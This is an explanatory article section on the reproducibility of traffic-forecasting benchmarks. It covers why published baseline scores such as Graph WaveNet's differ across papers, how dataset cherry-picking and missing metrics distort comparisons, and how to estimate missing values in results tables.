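No single correction factor can make the published scores match, because the difference between two papers can go in opposite directions on different metrics. On PEMS08, the Z-GCNETs paper reports a higher MAE for Graph WaveNet than the STSGCN paper (20.30 against 19.13) but a lower RMSE (30.82 against 31.05).

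### Where the gaps come from

Both models have public code, so Shao and colleagues attribute the differences in published scores to each team's data processing, training settings and evaluation code.

Data processing mainly means how a team rescales the data before training. Most teams standardise the data, but some, including the ASTGNN team, use the minimum and maximum to scale the values to a fixed range. Shao and colleagues consider standardising generally better. Rescaling can't fully explain the differences, though, because the ASTGNN paper has the best published score for Graph WaveNet and a poor one for DCRNN.

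The training settings include the loss, the error that the model learns to reduce. Most teams train on a masked MAE. The STGODE and Z-GCNETs teams trained on a plain MAE, which tends to give worse results, and the worst Graph WaveNet score in the table does come from the Z-GCNETs paper. Scores also depend on whether a team uses two common techniques, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, and curriculum learning, which starts with short horizons and adds longer ones later.

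Evaluation code includes the masking and averaging choices described in the previous section. Shao and colleagues don't measure the three causes separately, so each one's contribution to the 33% is unknown. Averaging over batches changed the MAE by less than 0.5% in the study of English roads, which suggests that most of a gap this large comes from training.

The benchmark's own scores also depend on how the models were tuned. Shao and colleagues kept each model's published architecture but searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) and similar settings on each data set, so that a model would do at least as well as in its original paper. Their score of 18.80 for Graph WaveNet comes from this careful search. A team that ran the code once with settings meant for other data may have honestly obtained 25.45.

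### How small the leads are

These gaps matter because the leads that researchers report are so small. In the comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues, with one data pipeline and three training runs per model, the two best models on each data set had these MAEs:

| Data set | Best | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 | PDFormer, 18.23 ± 0.06 | TESTAM, 18.73 ± 0.03 | 0.50 |
| PEMS07 | TESTAM, 20.05 ± 0.14 | STAEformer, 20.47 ± 0.09 | 0.42 |
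| PEMS08 | SAGT, 14.39 ± 0.11 | TESTAM, 14.64 ± 0.15 | 0.25 |
| METR-LA | TESTAM and STAEformer, 2.99 ± 0.05 | (tie) | 0.00 |
| PEMS-BAY | TESTAM, 1.53 ± 0.01 | STAEformer, 1.57 ± 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EXPY-TKY | TESTAM, 6.72 ± 0.06 | STAEformer, 6.78 ± 0.03 | 0.06 |

The published Graph WaveNet scores on PEMS04 differ by up to 8.79 vehicles, more than 17 times PDFormer's lead on that dataset. Even the best of them is 0.56 vehicles worse than the benchmark's run, a gap that is also larger than PDFormer's lead.

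Ghaffari and colleagues did not include Graph WaveNet (2019) as a separate baseline. It would have ranked third of ten on PEMS04 with its score from BasicTS+, just ahead of SAGT at 18.89, but last with its score from the STSGCN paper.

The choice of published score can reverse the ranking of two models. StemGNN, a 2020 model, has an MAE of 22.98 on PEMS04 in BasicTS+. That is 10% lower than the 25.45 that the StemGNN paper lists for Graph WaveNet, but 22% higher than Graph WaveNet's MAE in BasicTS+.

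When one team runs all the models, newer ones improve only slightly on older ones. In BasicTS+, two models published in 2022 share the best MAE on PEMS04, 18.32, which is 2.6% below Graph WaveNet's. On METR-LA, the best MAE is 5% below Graph WaveNet's. So a paper that claims to beat Graph WaveNet by 20% on PEMS04 has most likely compared its model with a weak run of Graph WaveNet. A claimed gain of 2% or 3% could be real, but a baseline score copied from another paper can't support it, because the uncertainty in that score is larger than the gain.

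The "±" in such tables measures how much the score changes when the same team retrains the same model from a different random start. It doesn't include the effect of anything another team would do differently. GC-MoE, a system that combines three trained forecasters, has a standard deviation of at most 0.01 in MAE because Ghaffari and colleagues retrained only the part that chooses between the forecasters.

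For some models, the random start alone can change the score a lot. StemGNN scored 33.47 ± 7.32 on PEMS07 because two of its three runs got stuck and stopped early. If those two scored about the same, they were near 37.7 and the third was near 25.0, so a team that trained StemGNN once could have published either score.

### Two baselines that needed repair

Ghaffari and colleagues describe two baselines whose published scores or code they could not simply reuse. The first is StemGNN. They list five ways in which its published scores differ from the usual protocol:

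- The scores are for a horizon of 3 steps and not the average over 12.
- On PEMS04, the model forecast speed and not flow.
- The version of PEMS07 had 228 sensors and not 883.
- The model trained on squared error on standardised data.
- The metrics did not mask missing readings.

Some of these differences are modest. TESTAM's MAE on PEMS07 is 18.79 at 3 steps and 20.05 over all 12. Other differences make it meaningless to compare the scores. *LibCity* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes PEMSD7(M), which contains speeds from 228 sensors on weekdays in May and June 2012, while PEMS07 contains flow from 883 sensors in a later year. If the StemGNN paper used PEMSD7(M), its scores can't be meaningfully compared with scores on PEMS07.

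The StemGNN paper may have forecast traffic flow on PEMS04, not speed. Shao and colleagues list it among the papers that report a DCRNN MAE of 24.70 on that dataset. An error that large makes sense in vehicles but not in miles per hour, since DCRNN's error on speed data is usually 2 or 3 mph. If the paper did forecast speed, its table compares its own model's speed error with the baselines' flow errors.

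The second case is a fault in TESTAM's released code. TESTAM contains several sub-models, called experts, and learns which one to rely on. To do so, it sets the loss of the worst expert to zero and divides each expert's loss by the sum of the rest. When no other expert has any loss, that sum is zero, and the division gives "not a number" (NaN). A second step can multiply zero by minus infinity, which also gives NaN.

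The NaN then spreads into the training objective. The masked error function replaces NaN with zero, as the Hugging Face function in the previous section does. Training programs usually keep the version of a model with the lowest validation error. Since no working version can have an error below zero, the program may save the broken version as the best one.

Ghaffari and colleagues fixed this by keeping the denominators above zero and checking for NaN. They do not say that the fault affected TESTAM's published scores, and the fixed TESTAM was the strongest baseline overall. But a team that ran the released code without noticing the fault could have got a much worse model or an impossibly good score.

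### When two benchmarks disagree

Running every model in one pipeline removes many of these problems, but the scores still depend on which pipeline is used. BasicTS+ and the comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues share four models and five data sets, and both follow the usual protocol. Each cell below lists the BasicTS+ MAE first.

| Model | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
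| STGCN | 19.76 / 20.36 | 22.25 / 23.54 | 16.19 / 16.66 | 3.11 / 3.13 | 1.63 / 1.69 |
| DCRNN | 19.66 / 20.71 | 21.16 / 30.43 | 15.23 / 15.64 | 3.03 / 3.59 | 1.59 / 2.03 |
| AGCRN | 19.28 / 19.40 | 20.68 / 20.66 | 15.78 / 15.86 | 3.16 / 3.19 | 1.60 / 1.62 |
| StemGNN | 22.98 / 22.96 | 22.50 / 33.47 | 16.90 / 17.53 | 3.72 / 3.71 | 1.99 / 1.92 |

Of the 20 pairs, 14 agree to within 5%, and AGCRN's scores are almost identical. DCRNN's scores differ most. Its MAE on PEMS07 is 44% higher in the second comparison, and the standard deviation of 1.35 over three runs is far too small to explain the gap. DCRNN beats STGCN on all five data sets in BasicTS+, but only on PEMS08 in the other comparison.

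Tuning is a likely reason. Shao and colleagues searched for good settings on each data set, while Ghaffari and colleagues kept each model's originally published learning rate and batch size, reducing the batch only when it did not fit in memory. They argue that one shared learning rate would penalise models designed for another. That is fair, but DCRNN's published settings were chosen for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and a network of 883 sensors may need different ones.

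Similar gaps appear in the neighbouring task of trajectory prediction, which forecasts the paths of individual road users. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, tested five published studies with their original code and preprocessing, and only two came within 5% of their published results. The other three were off by 8% to 22%, which the paper attributes to undocumented preprocessing. On the platform's own pipeline, the results agreed to within 3%. The sample is small and the test comes from the platform's developers, but it indicates that having the original code may not be enough to reproduce a published result.

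Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the urban forecasting papers in 11 leading conferences and journals had released their code and data, so they rebuilt 65 models for their library. Shao and colleagues still criticize earlier benchmarks, including LibCity and DL-Traff, because many of them train each baseline in its own pipeline.

Studies have also found different results when repeating a run. Ghaffari and colleagues reproduced a finished run of their own model to four decimal places on the same hardware and software. *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction* (2026) reports that standard software for graph neural networks gave different results even with the same random seed. The findings are compatible because they concern different software, but reporting a random seed doesn't guarantee that readers can reproduce a paper's scores.

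### Weak versions of simple baselines

A baseline's score can depend on how the baseline is specified. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) tests ARIMA with and without terms for the yearly cycle on a data set of chickenpox cases. Plain ARIMA has a test MSE of 0.827, 6% worse than the graph network GConvGRU at 0.779. Adding the yearly terms lowers ARIMA's MSE to 0.728, about 7% better than GConvGRU.

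This comparison isn't quite fair to GConvGRU, which did not receive the yearly terms. When Martin and colleagues combined it with the improved ARIMA, the combination scored 0.722, about the same as ARIMA alone, so the graph network adds very little here once the simple model is well specified. On the traffic data, the better linear baselines substantially narrowed the gap to the graph networks but did not overtake them.

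The audit also found that PyTorch Geometric Temporal, a widely used library, supplies the chickenpox data and PedalMe, a small data set of bicycle deliveries, as changes from one period to the next instead of the original values. A model's error on the changes is not comparable with its error on the original values, and a team that loads the data from the library may not know which version it has.

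Later papers tend to reuse the published scores of a weak baseline. The benchmark that Li and colleagues published with their model DGCRN in 2021 repeats the ARIMA scores from the 2017 DCRNN paper. DGCRN beat the baselines by 2% to 4% on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY.

### Choosing the data sets

A paper can run every baseline carefully and still give a misleading picture if its data sets were chosen to suit its own model. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this effect can be by running 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on 13 varied data sets. It then examined every small selection of those data sets to find which methods could rank first in at least one selection.

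With four data sets, reportedly the usual number, six of the 13 methods could look like the best, and ten could rank in the top three. With three data sets, seven could look like the best and twelve could rank in the top three. Using six data sets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but ten methods can still reach the top three.

Informer, a neural network for long-horizon forecasting, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set, but choosing a particular five data sets could make it the overall winner. ETS, a classical method, tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank, and its rank varied much less.

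These figures describe what a determined author could do and don't measure what authors actually do. The study also ranks methods by sMAPE, which is a poor measure of accuracy on M5, one of its data sets, because most values there are zero. Some of the changes in rank may therefore come from the metric rather than the methods.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) contains a cruder demonstration from a related field, time series classification. It tests a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beat the standard one on each of 20 data sets picked from the archive, but was no improvement on the archive as a whole. The paper points out that an outsider can't tell whether an author chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

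The choice of data can also decide which side of a scientific dispute a paper supports. Around 2022, researchers disagreed about whether simple linear models forecast better than Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models. Shao and colleagues tested both on two kinds of data. On the electricity data set ETTh2, which has no stable pattern, the best linear model had a 4% lower MAE than the best of three Transformers. On PEMS04, which has a regular daily cycle, the best linear model's MAE was 39% higher.

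Most traffic papers also use the same few data sets. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that the reported progress may partly be adaptation to a handful of sensor networks. The survey doesn't measure this, but one experiment supports the concern. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on the usual PEMS data and tested them on the same sensors and dates in a later year. Graph WaveNet, AGCRN, STAEformer and two other leading models did much worse. An LSTM, an older type of network that looks at each sensor separately, did about as well as before.

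The usual PEMS04 test set covers only 12 days, from 17 to 28 February 2018. A model's score measures its error only on those days, and models might rank differently a year later, when drivers have changed their routes.

### When copying is reasonable

Copying published scores saves a lot of computation. The comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues, with eight baselines, six data sets and three runs each, requires 144 training runs. In BasicTS+, DCRNN took about 325 seconds for one pass through the PEMS07 training data on a good graphics card. With up to 200 passes and three runs, one baseline on one data set can take 54 hours. A small research group may not have enough computing time to do this for every model.

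Another argument for copying published scores is that a model's authors know best how to train it. A rival team has little incentive to tune the baselines, and a poor re-run may make them look worse than they are. When Ghaffari and colleagues re-ran DCRNN on METR-LA, its average MAE over the whole hour was 3.59, about what its authors had published for the 60-minute horizon alone, which is the hardest. Copying the published scores would have been fairer in this case.

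But that argument only works if the copied score comes from the team that built the model. DCRNN appeared in 2017, two years before the paper that introduced PEMS04 and PEMS08, so every DCRNN row for those data sets comes from a re-run by another team. The five papers that share a row very probably relied on tuning by the STSGCN team, which was presenting a competing model.

A model's original settings may also fail on new data. Li and colleagues ran most of their baselines with the default settings from the original papers. On METR-LA, ASTGCN, a model its authors had tested on traffic flow, had MAEs of 4.86, 5.43 and 6.51 at 15, 30 and 60 minutes, all worse than the historical average's 4.16. A trained network that uses the latest readings should easily beat a plain average at 15 minutes, so these scores probably reflect the settings or the missing readings rather than the model.

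A compromise is to re-run the baseline and report the better of its published and new scores, as the Fed-CI paper in the first section does. This protects the baseline from a careless re-run, and any mistake in the new team's training counts against their own claim. Both scores must still come from the same protocol. StemGNN's published score, for example, might be better only because it covers an easier horizon.

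If a team can only copy baseline scores, the lowest one published under the same protocol is the safest to use. A new model with an MAE of 18.0 on PEMS04 would beat every Graph WaveNet score in the first table, so the claim of an improvement would hold whichever paper the baseline came from. A model with an MAE of 20 would beat most of those scores but still be worse than Graph WaveNet's lowest.

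## Why a metric is missing for some methods

Zeros in the data are almost never the reason a table has a MAPE for some methods and a dash for others. Anyone who has a method's forecasts and the actual values can compute MAE, RMSE, MAPE and WAPE within seconds. For PEMS04, one method's forecasts for the usual test set are about 12.5 million numbers, or roughly 50 megabytes.

MAPE divides by the actual values, which are the same for every method. A single zero therefore makes MAPE undefined for every method on that test set. If there are no zeros, or a mask removes them, MAPE is defined for every method. So zeros can't explain the dashes for FLoS and FedGTP in the Fed-CI table in the first section, because GRU has a MAPE on the same data.

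A dash in place of a metric usually means that someone could have computed the metric but did not report it. Only some of the reasons for leaving it out are sound.

### When a metric really is undefined for one method

A few metrics restrict the forecast itself, and these can fail for one method and work for another.

| Metric | What can make it undefined | Can this affect one method only? |
|---|---|---|
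| MAE, MSE, RMSE | Nothing, if the forecasts are valid numbers | No |
| MAPE | An actual value of zero | No |
| WAPE | Actual values that are all zero | No |
| MASE, RMSSE | A training series that never changes | No |
| sMAPE | A forecast and an actual value that are both zero | Yes |
| RMSLE | A forecast of −1 or lower | Yes |

RMSLE, the root mean squared logarithmic error, compares the logarithms of 1 + forecast and 1 + actual value. A linear model that forecasts −3 trips for a quiet bicycle station has an MAE but no RMSLE, because the logarithm of −2 is undefined. A neural network that can't output negative numbers has both. The usual remedy is to set every method's negative forecasts to zero before scoring.

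Invalid forecasts can also cause missing scores. If training breaks down and a model outputs "not a number", it has no valid score on any metric. Its whole row in the comparison table would be empty, so this can't explain a row that has an MAE but no MAPE.

A metric can also be missing because methods were tested on different data or with different masks. Suppose a table takes one row from a paper that masked the zeros and another from a paper that kept them. Only the first paper could report a MAPE. The two MAEs are not comparable either, because they cover different data points, so a missing MAPE can be a sign that the other metrics in the table are not comparable.

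Finally, software can make MAPE look undefined for only some methods. The Python library pandas skips "not a number" entries by default when it averages. Suppose a product sells on four days out of ten and a method forecasts zero every day. The six days without sales give 0/0, which pandas skips, and the other four give errors of 100%, so the MAPE is 100%. A method that forecasts 0.1 units every day gets an infinite MAPE, which an author may well print as a dash. The first method isn't better than the second, and neither should have a MAPE here.

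### The original paper did not print the metric

A comparison that copies a baseline's published scores can include only the metrics in the baseline's paper, which probably explains the dashes for FLoS and FedGTP. The Fed-CI paper reports its own reproduction of a baseline only where that was better than the published result. If the published result was better but had no MAPE, the reproduction still had one, but it came from worse forecasts. Printing it beside the published MAE would have combined two different runs in one row.

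Other papers do fill gaps by combining scores from different sources. *Spatiotemporal Observer Design for Predictive Learning of High-Dimensional Data* (2024) compares a new model with nine earlier ones on TaxiBJ, a data set of Beijing taxi flows. To avoid bias, it uses published results for the baselines, but it takes the MSEs mainly from one paper and the other metrics from another. The rows have no gaps, but there may be no single set of forecasts with all the scores in a row. Scores from two runs of the same model can differ by a third, as the published Graph WaveNet scores do, so a combined row could show a trade-off between MSE and MAE that neither run had.

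Rerunning the baseline is better than leaving a dash, and a dash is better than a combined row. Rerunning often takes little time. In the BasicTS+ benchmark by Shao and colleagues, one pass through the PEMS08 training data took 35 seconds for DCRNN and 7.5 seconds for STGCN, so a hundred passes would take about an hour for DCRNN and 12 minutes for STGCN. Both models have public code, so a missing MAPE for either on PEMS08 would be hard to excuse.

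### The published number follows another protocol

Sometimes the metric exists but measures something else. StemGNN's published scores, for example, are for a horizon of 3 steps, so a table of 12-step averages should leave them out. Public transport research has the same problem on a larger scale. Caicedo and colleagues picked five well-known papers on short-term passenger forecasts, one for each common method. Arranged by metric, their published results look like this:

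| Method | What it forecast | Time step | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 3 stations | 15 minutes | 3.39% | – |
| SARIMA | Whole network | 1 month | 7.13% | – |
| MLP (simple neural network) | 1 line | 15 minutes | 5.04% | – |
| CNN (convolutional network) | 1,091 lines | 1 hour | – | 20.98% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 3 stations | 10 minutes | – | 16.91% |

Every row is missing at least one metric, but filling the gaps would not make the methods much easier to compare. SARIMA's 7.13% and LSTM's 16.91% would not be comparable even if both were MAPEs, because monthly totals for a whole network are far easier to forecast than ten-minute counts at a station. Caicedo and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers on the subject and found it "virtually impossible" to establish which methods were best.

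They therefore wrote their own versions of all five methods and scored them on the same Bogotá data with the same metric, so no scores were missing. But this changed the methods. The published LSTM had three networks, for patterns within the day, across days and across weeks, while the new version has one because the Bogotá data are daily. A poor score for the new LSTM is therefore weak evidence against the published one. For ARIMA, they left out a part that models how much demand fluctuates, since it doesn't affect the forecast.

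Authors can reasonably omit a number that was measured under a different protocol, as long as they explain why. If they print it without a warning, readers will compare it with the others.

### The run failed or exceeded the memory

If a method needs more memory than the researchers have, it produces no forecasts, so every metric in its row should be blank. This is a good reason for a blank, and it is useful to readers because it shows that the method needs a lot of memory.

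When a method runs out of memory, the comparison should give the settings used, because memory use depends on them. *Does Vector Quantization Fail in Spatio-Temporal Forecasting?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents SVQ, an add-on that replaces a forecasting model's internal signals with combinations of patterns from a fixed collection, the codebook. SVQ-raw, an exact but slower version, needs resources that grow with the square of the codebook's size. It ran with smaller codebooks but ran out of memory with 4,096 patterns. Reporting only "out of memory" would suggest that SVQ-raw does not work at all.

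BasicTS+ has a less clear case. STEP, a model that first trains on long histories and then learns to forecast, has "N/A" in every row for two of the six traffic data sets. Shao and colleagues do not explain why. The table compares it with D²STGNN, another of the most accurate models in the benchmark:

| Data set | Sensors | STEP, MAE | D²STGNN, MAE | STEP, seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
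| PEMS08 | 170 | 14.00 | 14.10 | 421 |
| METR-LA | 207 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 497 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 18.32 | 18.32 | 746 |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1,407 |
| PEMS03 | 358 | N/A | 14.63 | N/A |
| PEMS07 | 883 | N/A | 19.49 | N/A |

Lack of memory would naturally explain STEP's missing results on PEMS07, which has by far the most sensors. The benchmark's rule was to halve the batch after each memory failure, from 64 samples down to 8, so STEP would have had to run out of memory even with a batch of 8. Lack of memory is a weaker explanation for PEMS03, which has only 10% more sensors than PEMS-BAY.

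Computing time does not explain the PEMS03 gap either. On the four data sets where it ran, STEP took 5 to 13 times as long per pass as DCRNN. At that rate it would need 9 to 22 minutes per pass on PEMS03, compared with 23 on PEMS-BAY. Unfamiliarity with the model doesn't explain the gap, because Shao led the team that built STEP. The parameter count is also "N/A", although counting parameters doesn't require a finished run. This suggests that the team may never have set STEP up for these two data sets.

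The gaps matter because STEP has the lowest MAE, or ties for it, on three of the four data sets where it ran. The label "N/A" is also unhelpful because it can mean "not applicable" or "not available".

### The method does not produce that kind of number

Some blanks are correct because the quantity doesn't exist for the method. A model that only predicts whether a road is congested has no MAE in miles per hour. In BasicTS+, LightGBM has error scores but dashes for its parameter count and its time per training pass. It is made of decision trees, so it has no parameters in the sense that a neural network does and doesn't train in passes through the data.

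Authors sometimes put a number in such a cell anyway. *BjTT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) released three months of speeds for 1,260 Beijing roads, with short texts that list the time and events such as accidents and road closures. It compared six forecasting models with LDM, a diffusion model of the kind that generates images from text. LDM turns the text for a given moment into a map of speeds without seeing any earlier speeds, so it has no forecast horizon.

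Their results table, however, has rows for 20, 40 and 60 minutes ahead. To fill them, Zhang and colleagues split LDM's test set into three consecutive periods and put the score for one period in each row. These are the MAEs on the complete data set for LDM and two of the forecasting models:

| Row | STGCN | MTGNN | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.56 | 3.60 | 3.30 |
| 40 minutes | 3.85 | 3.74 | 3.26 |
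| 60 minutes | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.24 |

LDM has no forecast horizon, so its accuracy can't depend on one. Its error appears to fall slightly as the horizon grows, and Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as robust across the intervals, but the small differences between the rows only reflect which weeks the test covered. The comparison should report a single MAE for the whole test set, about 3.27 if the three periods are equally long, and leave the horizon rows blank.

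LDM's MAE is lower than that of the other models, but it is not a forecast error. LDM's text describes events at the moment for which it generates speeds, including accidents that a forecaster an hour earlier couldn't have known about. The table does not show this advantage.

A wrong value can be harder to notice than a blank cell. In the long-horizon results of BasicTS+, LightGBM has the same RMSE (57.74) and WAPE (14.94%) on PEMS04 and PEMS08, but different MAEs (34.55 and 38.15). Dividing the MAE by the WAPE gives the average flow, which is about 217 vehicles for most other models on PEMS04 and 231 on PEMS08. LightGBM's PEMS04 row gives 231, so it very probably contains the PEMS08 results. Dashes in that row would have made it clear that the results were missing.

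### The authors chose not to print it

Authors who ran every method themselves can compute every metric for each one, so if a metric is missing, they chose to leave it out. Lack of space can explain why a whole column is missing but not why one cell is blank.

Leaving out a method's scores can be fair to that method. In the Fed-CI table, CNFGNN's row is empty because the reproduction fell short of its published performance. The omission protects CNFGNN from a careless re-run, and it does not favor Fed-CI, which would easily have beaten the reproduced scores. Still, printing those scores with a note would have shown readers how poor the reproduction was.

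A missing number is more suspicious if it would have counted against the paper's claim. In the comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues, PDFormer had a lower MAE and RMSE than STGCN on PEMS07 but a much higher MAPE. If PDFormer's developers had published those results with a dash for STGCN's MAPE, PDFormer would have looked better on every metric reported for both models. Readers can almost never prove intent from a table, but they can check which method the gap helps.

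### Leaving out a metric for every method

Dropping a metric for all methods, rather than only some, gives no method an advantage from a gap in its own row. Authors who do this usually give a reason related to the data.

Shao and colleagues report MAE, RMSE and WAPE in their long-horizon comparison but omit MAPE because the data sets commonly used for long-horizon forecasting contain many zeros. This treats all methods equally, but the reason doesn't justify omitting MAPE for every data set. The comparison includes PEMS04 and PEMS08, for which the same paper reports MAPEs at the 12-step horizon, and ETTh1, for which it reports MAPEs of 64% to 70% elsewhere. Since WAPE normally ranks methods in the same order as MAE, the long-horizon table has no metric that would reveal poor forecasts at low values.

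*Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* replaces MAPE with WAPE for all methods because MAPE divides by each sales figure, and most M5 sales figures are zero. The WAPEs of its models range from 69.5% to 73.3%. Its measure of how much forecasts jump from day to day has a similar problem, because it divides each product's average jump by the product's average sales plus 0.000001. A product that sells nothing in the test period and whose forecasts move by 0.01 units a day would score 10,000, and forty such products among 1,000 would be enough to produce an average of 400.

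The published averages are between 374 and 452, but the typical jump is only about a tenth to a sixth of average sales, so products without sales must account for nearly all of the score. The paper warns that slow-selling products can inflate the score and treats it only as a relative measure. The paper's reported improvement of 40% to 46% over XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, therefore mostly reflects forecasts for products that did not sell.

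Hamad and colleagues exclude MAPE for a different reason. They test how well traffic models perform when sensors fail, and standardise the data so they can average the errors for flow, speed and occupancy into one score. Percentage errors are meaningless on standardised data, so excluding MAPE is right.

The omission makes Hamad and colleagues' results harder to apply. They take their 10% error limit for a usable forecast from a guide for transport agencies, but report their errors in standard deviations. If speeds average 60 mph with a standard deviation of 10 mph, an error of 10% of the average is 6 mph, or 0.6 standard deviations. The equivalent number of standard deviations would be different for flow. A separate MAPE for speed in the original units would have avoided the conversion.

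Zhang and colleagues report only MAE and RMSE for their Beijing speeds, "following some previous works", and give no reason related to the data. They omit MAPE for every method, but MAPE usually works well on road speeds and gives extra weight to errors in traffic jams, a main subject of their paper.

### Three dashes traced to their sources

A dash on a leaderboard, a web page that collects results from many papers, may not reflect what the original papers contain. *Time Series Forecasting On Traffic 720* ranks models on 862 hourly series from road sensors, with a horizon of 720 hours, or 30 days:

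| Model | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| xPatch | 0.273 | 0.437 |
| TSMixer | – | 0.424 |
| PRformer | – | 0.421 |

PRformer's MAE exists. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PRformer*, report an MSE of 0.421 and an MAE of 0.258 for this data set and horizon, so someone copied one number and not the other. The missing number changes the picture, because xPatch is first on the leaderboard and has the only MAE, but PRformer's is 5.5% lower. (The two papers may have used different settings. PRformer's forecasts use the previous 720 hours as input.)

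The dash also hides the metric on which PRformer does best, MAE. Yu and colleagues trained PRformer on absolute error, whereas PatchTST, an earlier model, normally trains on squared error. PRformer's MAE is 9.8% lower than PatchTST's, but its MSE is only 2.5% lower. Readers who saw only the MSE would underestimate PRformer's lead, but they need it alongside the MAE to judge how much of that lead comes from the training objective.

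TSMixer's missing MAE is harder to fill in because two different models have that name, according to *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of small forecasting models. The leaderboard lists the one by Ekambaram and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Lightweight MLP-Mixer Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. An MAE from the other TSMixer paper would be a different model's error. The right source should also contain the row's MSE of 0.424.

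For SVQ, the add-on with the codebook, MAPE is missing from the original paper itself. Chen and colleagues report MSE, MAE and two measures of image quality on the Beijing taxi data. A table with a MAPE column for these data has to leave SVQ's entry blank unless someone reruns the method. The paper's baseline scores come from *OpenSTL* (2023), a benchmark that treats the city as a small image, uses video-prediction metrics and reports no MAPE for any model.

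SVQ lacks a MAPE because of a convention in another field, not because of the taxi data. *Unified Data Management and Comprehensive Performance Evaluation for Urban Spatial-Temporal Prediction* (2023) reports a MAPE for every model on Beijing taxi flows, such as 13.98% for Graph WaveNet on the 2014 data.

Calculating an RMSE to fill SVQ's row would be risky too. The square root of its MSE (0.3191) is 0.565, but its MAE is 14.64, and RMSE can never be below MAE. The MSE and MAE are very probably sums over a whole frame, which has 32 × 32 cells and two channels (taxis entering and leaving), or 2,048 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing both by 2,048, then taking the square root of the MSE, gives an MAE of 0.0071 and an RMSE of 0.0125 per value. The RMSE is then 1.75 times the MAE, which is normal for traffic data.

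SVQ's MAE of 14.64 is not comparable with MTGNN's MAE of 11.48 on the 2014 data in the urban benchmark. SVQ's figure is a sum of scaled errors over a frame, while MTGNN's is an average in taxis, so the higher number does not show that SVQ is worse.

### Does the reason apply equally to the other methods?

Readers can test most explanations for a missing metric by checking whether the stated reason also applies to the methods that have a value. "MAPE is undefined because of zeros" fails this test if the comparison includes a MAPE for any other method. Either the explanation is wrong or the methods were scored on different points, in which case comparing their MAEs is also doubtful.

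The test also works for reasons that sound more practical. A paper might leave out STEP's score on PEMS03 because the original STEP paper did not use that data set. But DCRNN is older than PEMS03, so every DCRNN score on it comes from another team's run. If the table includes a DCRNN score, the authors or an earlier team ran DCRNN on PEMS03 without doing the same for STEP. The test also applies to "no public code" if the table includes methods that the authors implemented from a description, as Caicedo and colleagues did for all five of theirs.

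A reason for a missing metric is plausible if it applies only to the method with the blank, such as a memory failure or a different kind of output. The reader should then check that the reason also explains which metrics are missing. A failed run produces no metrics, so it can't explain a missing MAPE when the MAE is reported.

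## What can be concluded from an incomplete table

Readers can calculate some missing values in a results table exactly and estimate others. For the rest, they need a rule for comparing methods despite the blanks, and the choice of rule can change which method ranks first.

### Metrics that convert into each other

RMSE and MSE contain the same information if they cover the same scored points, since squaring the RMSE gives the MSE. This conversion works only for a single score over all points, because squaring an average of RMSEs from several horizons usually gives too low an MSE.

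WAPE is the MAE divided by the mean actual value. A reader who doesn't know the mean can calculate it from any row of the same table that has both metrics. In the short-horizon results of BasicTS+, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, dividing MAE by WAPE on PEMS07 gives between 312 and 313 vehicles for all 14 models with scores. If AGCRN's WAPE were missing, a reader could divide its MAE of 20.68 by 312.8 to get 6.61%.

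A single factor converts errors on standardised data to the original units only if every series has the same standard deviation. Shao and colleagues report the MAE on both scales for four models on ETTh2, a set of electricity transformer measurements. The MAE in original units is 7.5 times the standardised MAE for PatchTST but 8.2 times for Crossformer, because the two models' errors are distributed differently across the series.

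MAE gives only a lower and a very loose upper limit for RMSE, as an earlier section explained. MAPE can't be calculated from the other metrics at all. Here are two forecasts of the same two actual values, 100 and 10:

| | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error where the actual value is 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Error where the actual value is 10 | 1 | 9 |
| MAE | 5 | 5 |
| RMSE | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| WAPE | 9.1% | 9.1% |
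| MAPE | 9.5% | 45.5% |

Swapping errors between actual values can change MAPE but not MAE, RMSE or WAPE, because only MAPE depends on which error belongs to which actual value. MAPE is guaranteed only to lie between the MAE divided by the largest actual value and the MAE divided by the smallest. With an MAE of 5 and actual values from 10 to 100, as here, MAPE could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. On masked traffic counts, where the smallest value is 1, MAPE could be as high as 2,000% with an MAE of 20 vehicles.

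### Estimating a missing MAPE

An estimate can be much narrower than these limits if the table includes MAPE for similar methods. In the Fed-CI table in the first section, FLoS and FedGTP have an MAE on PEMS04 but no MAPE. Dividing MAE by MAPE gives 140.6 vehicles for GRU, 138.5 for LSTM and 139.5 for Fed-CI. If the ratio is also about 139.5 for FLoS and FedGTP, their MAPEs are about 20.5% and 18.4%, both much worse than Fed-CI's 12.75%.

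For FedGTP to beat Fed-CI on MAPE, its ratio would have to be above 201, which is 1.44 times Fed-CI's. This is very unlikely, since the 15 models on PEMS04 in BasicTS+ have ratios between 139 and 147. Such a gap is still possible, because in the comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues, STGCN's ratio on PEMS08 was 1.46 times PDFormer's. The estimate also assumes that the FLoS and FedGTP scores cover the same points as the others, which is uncertain if they were copied from other papers.

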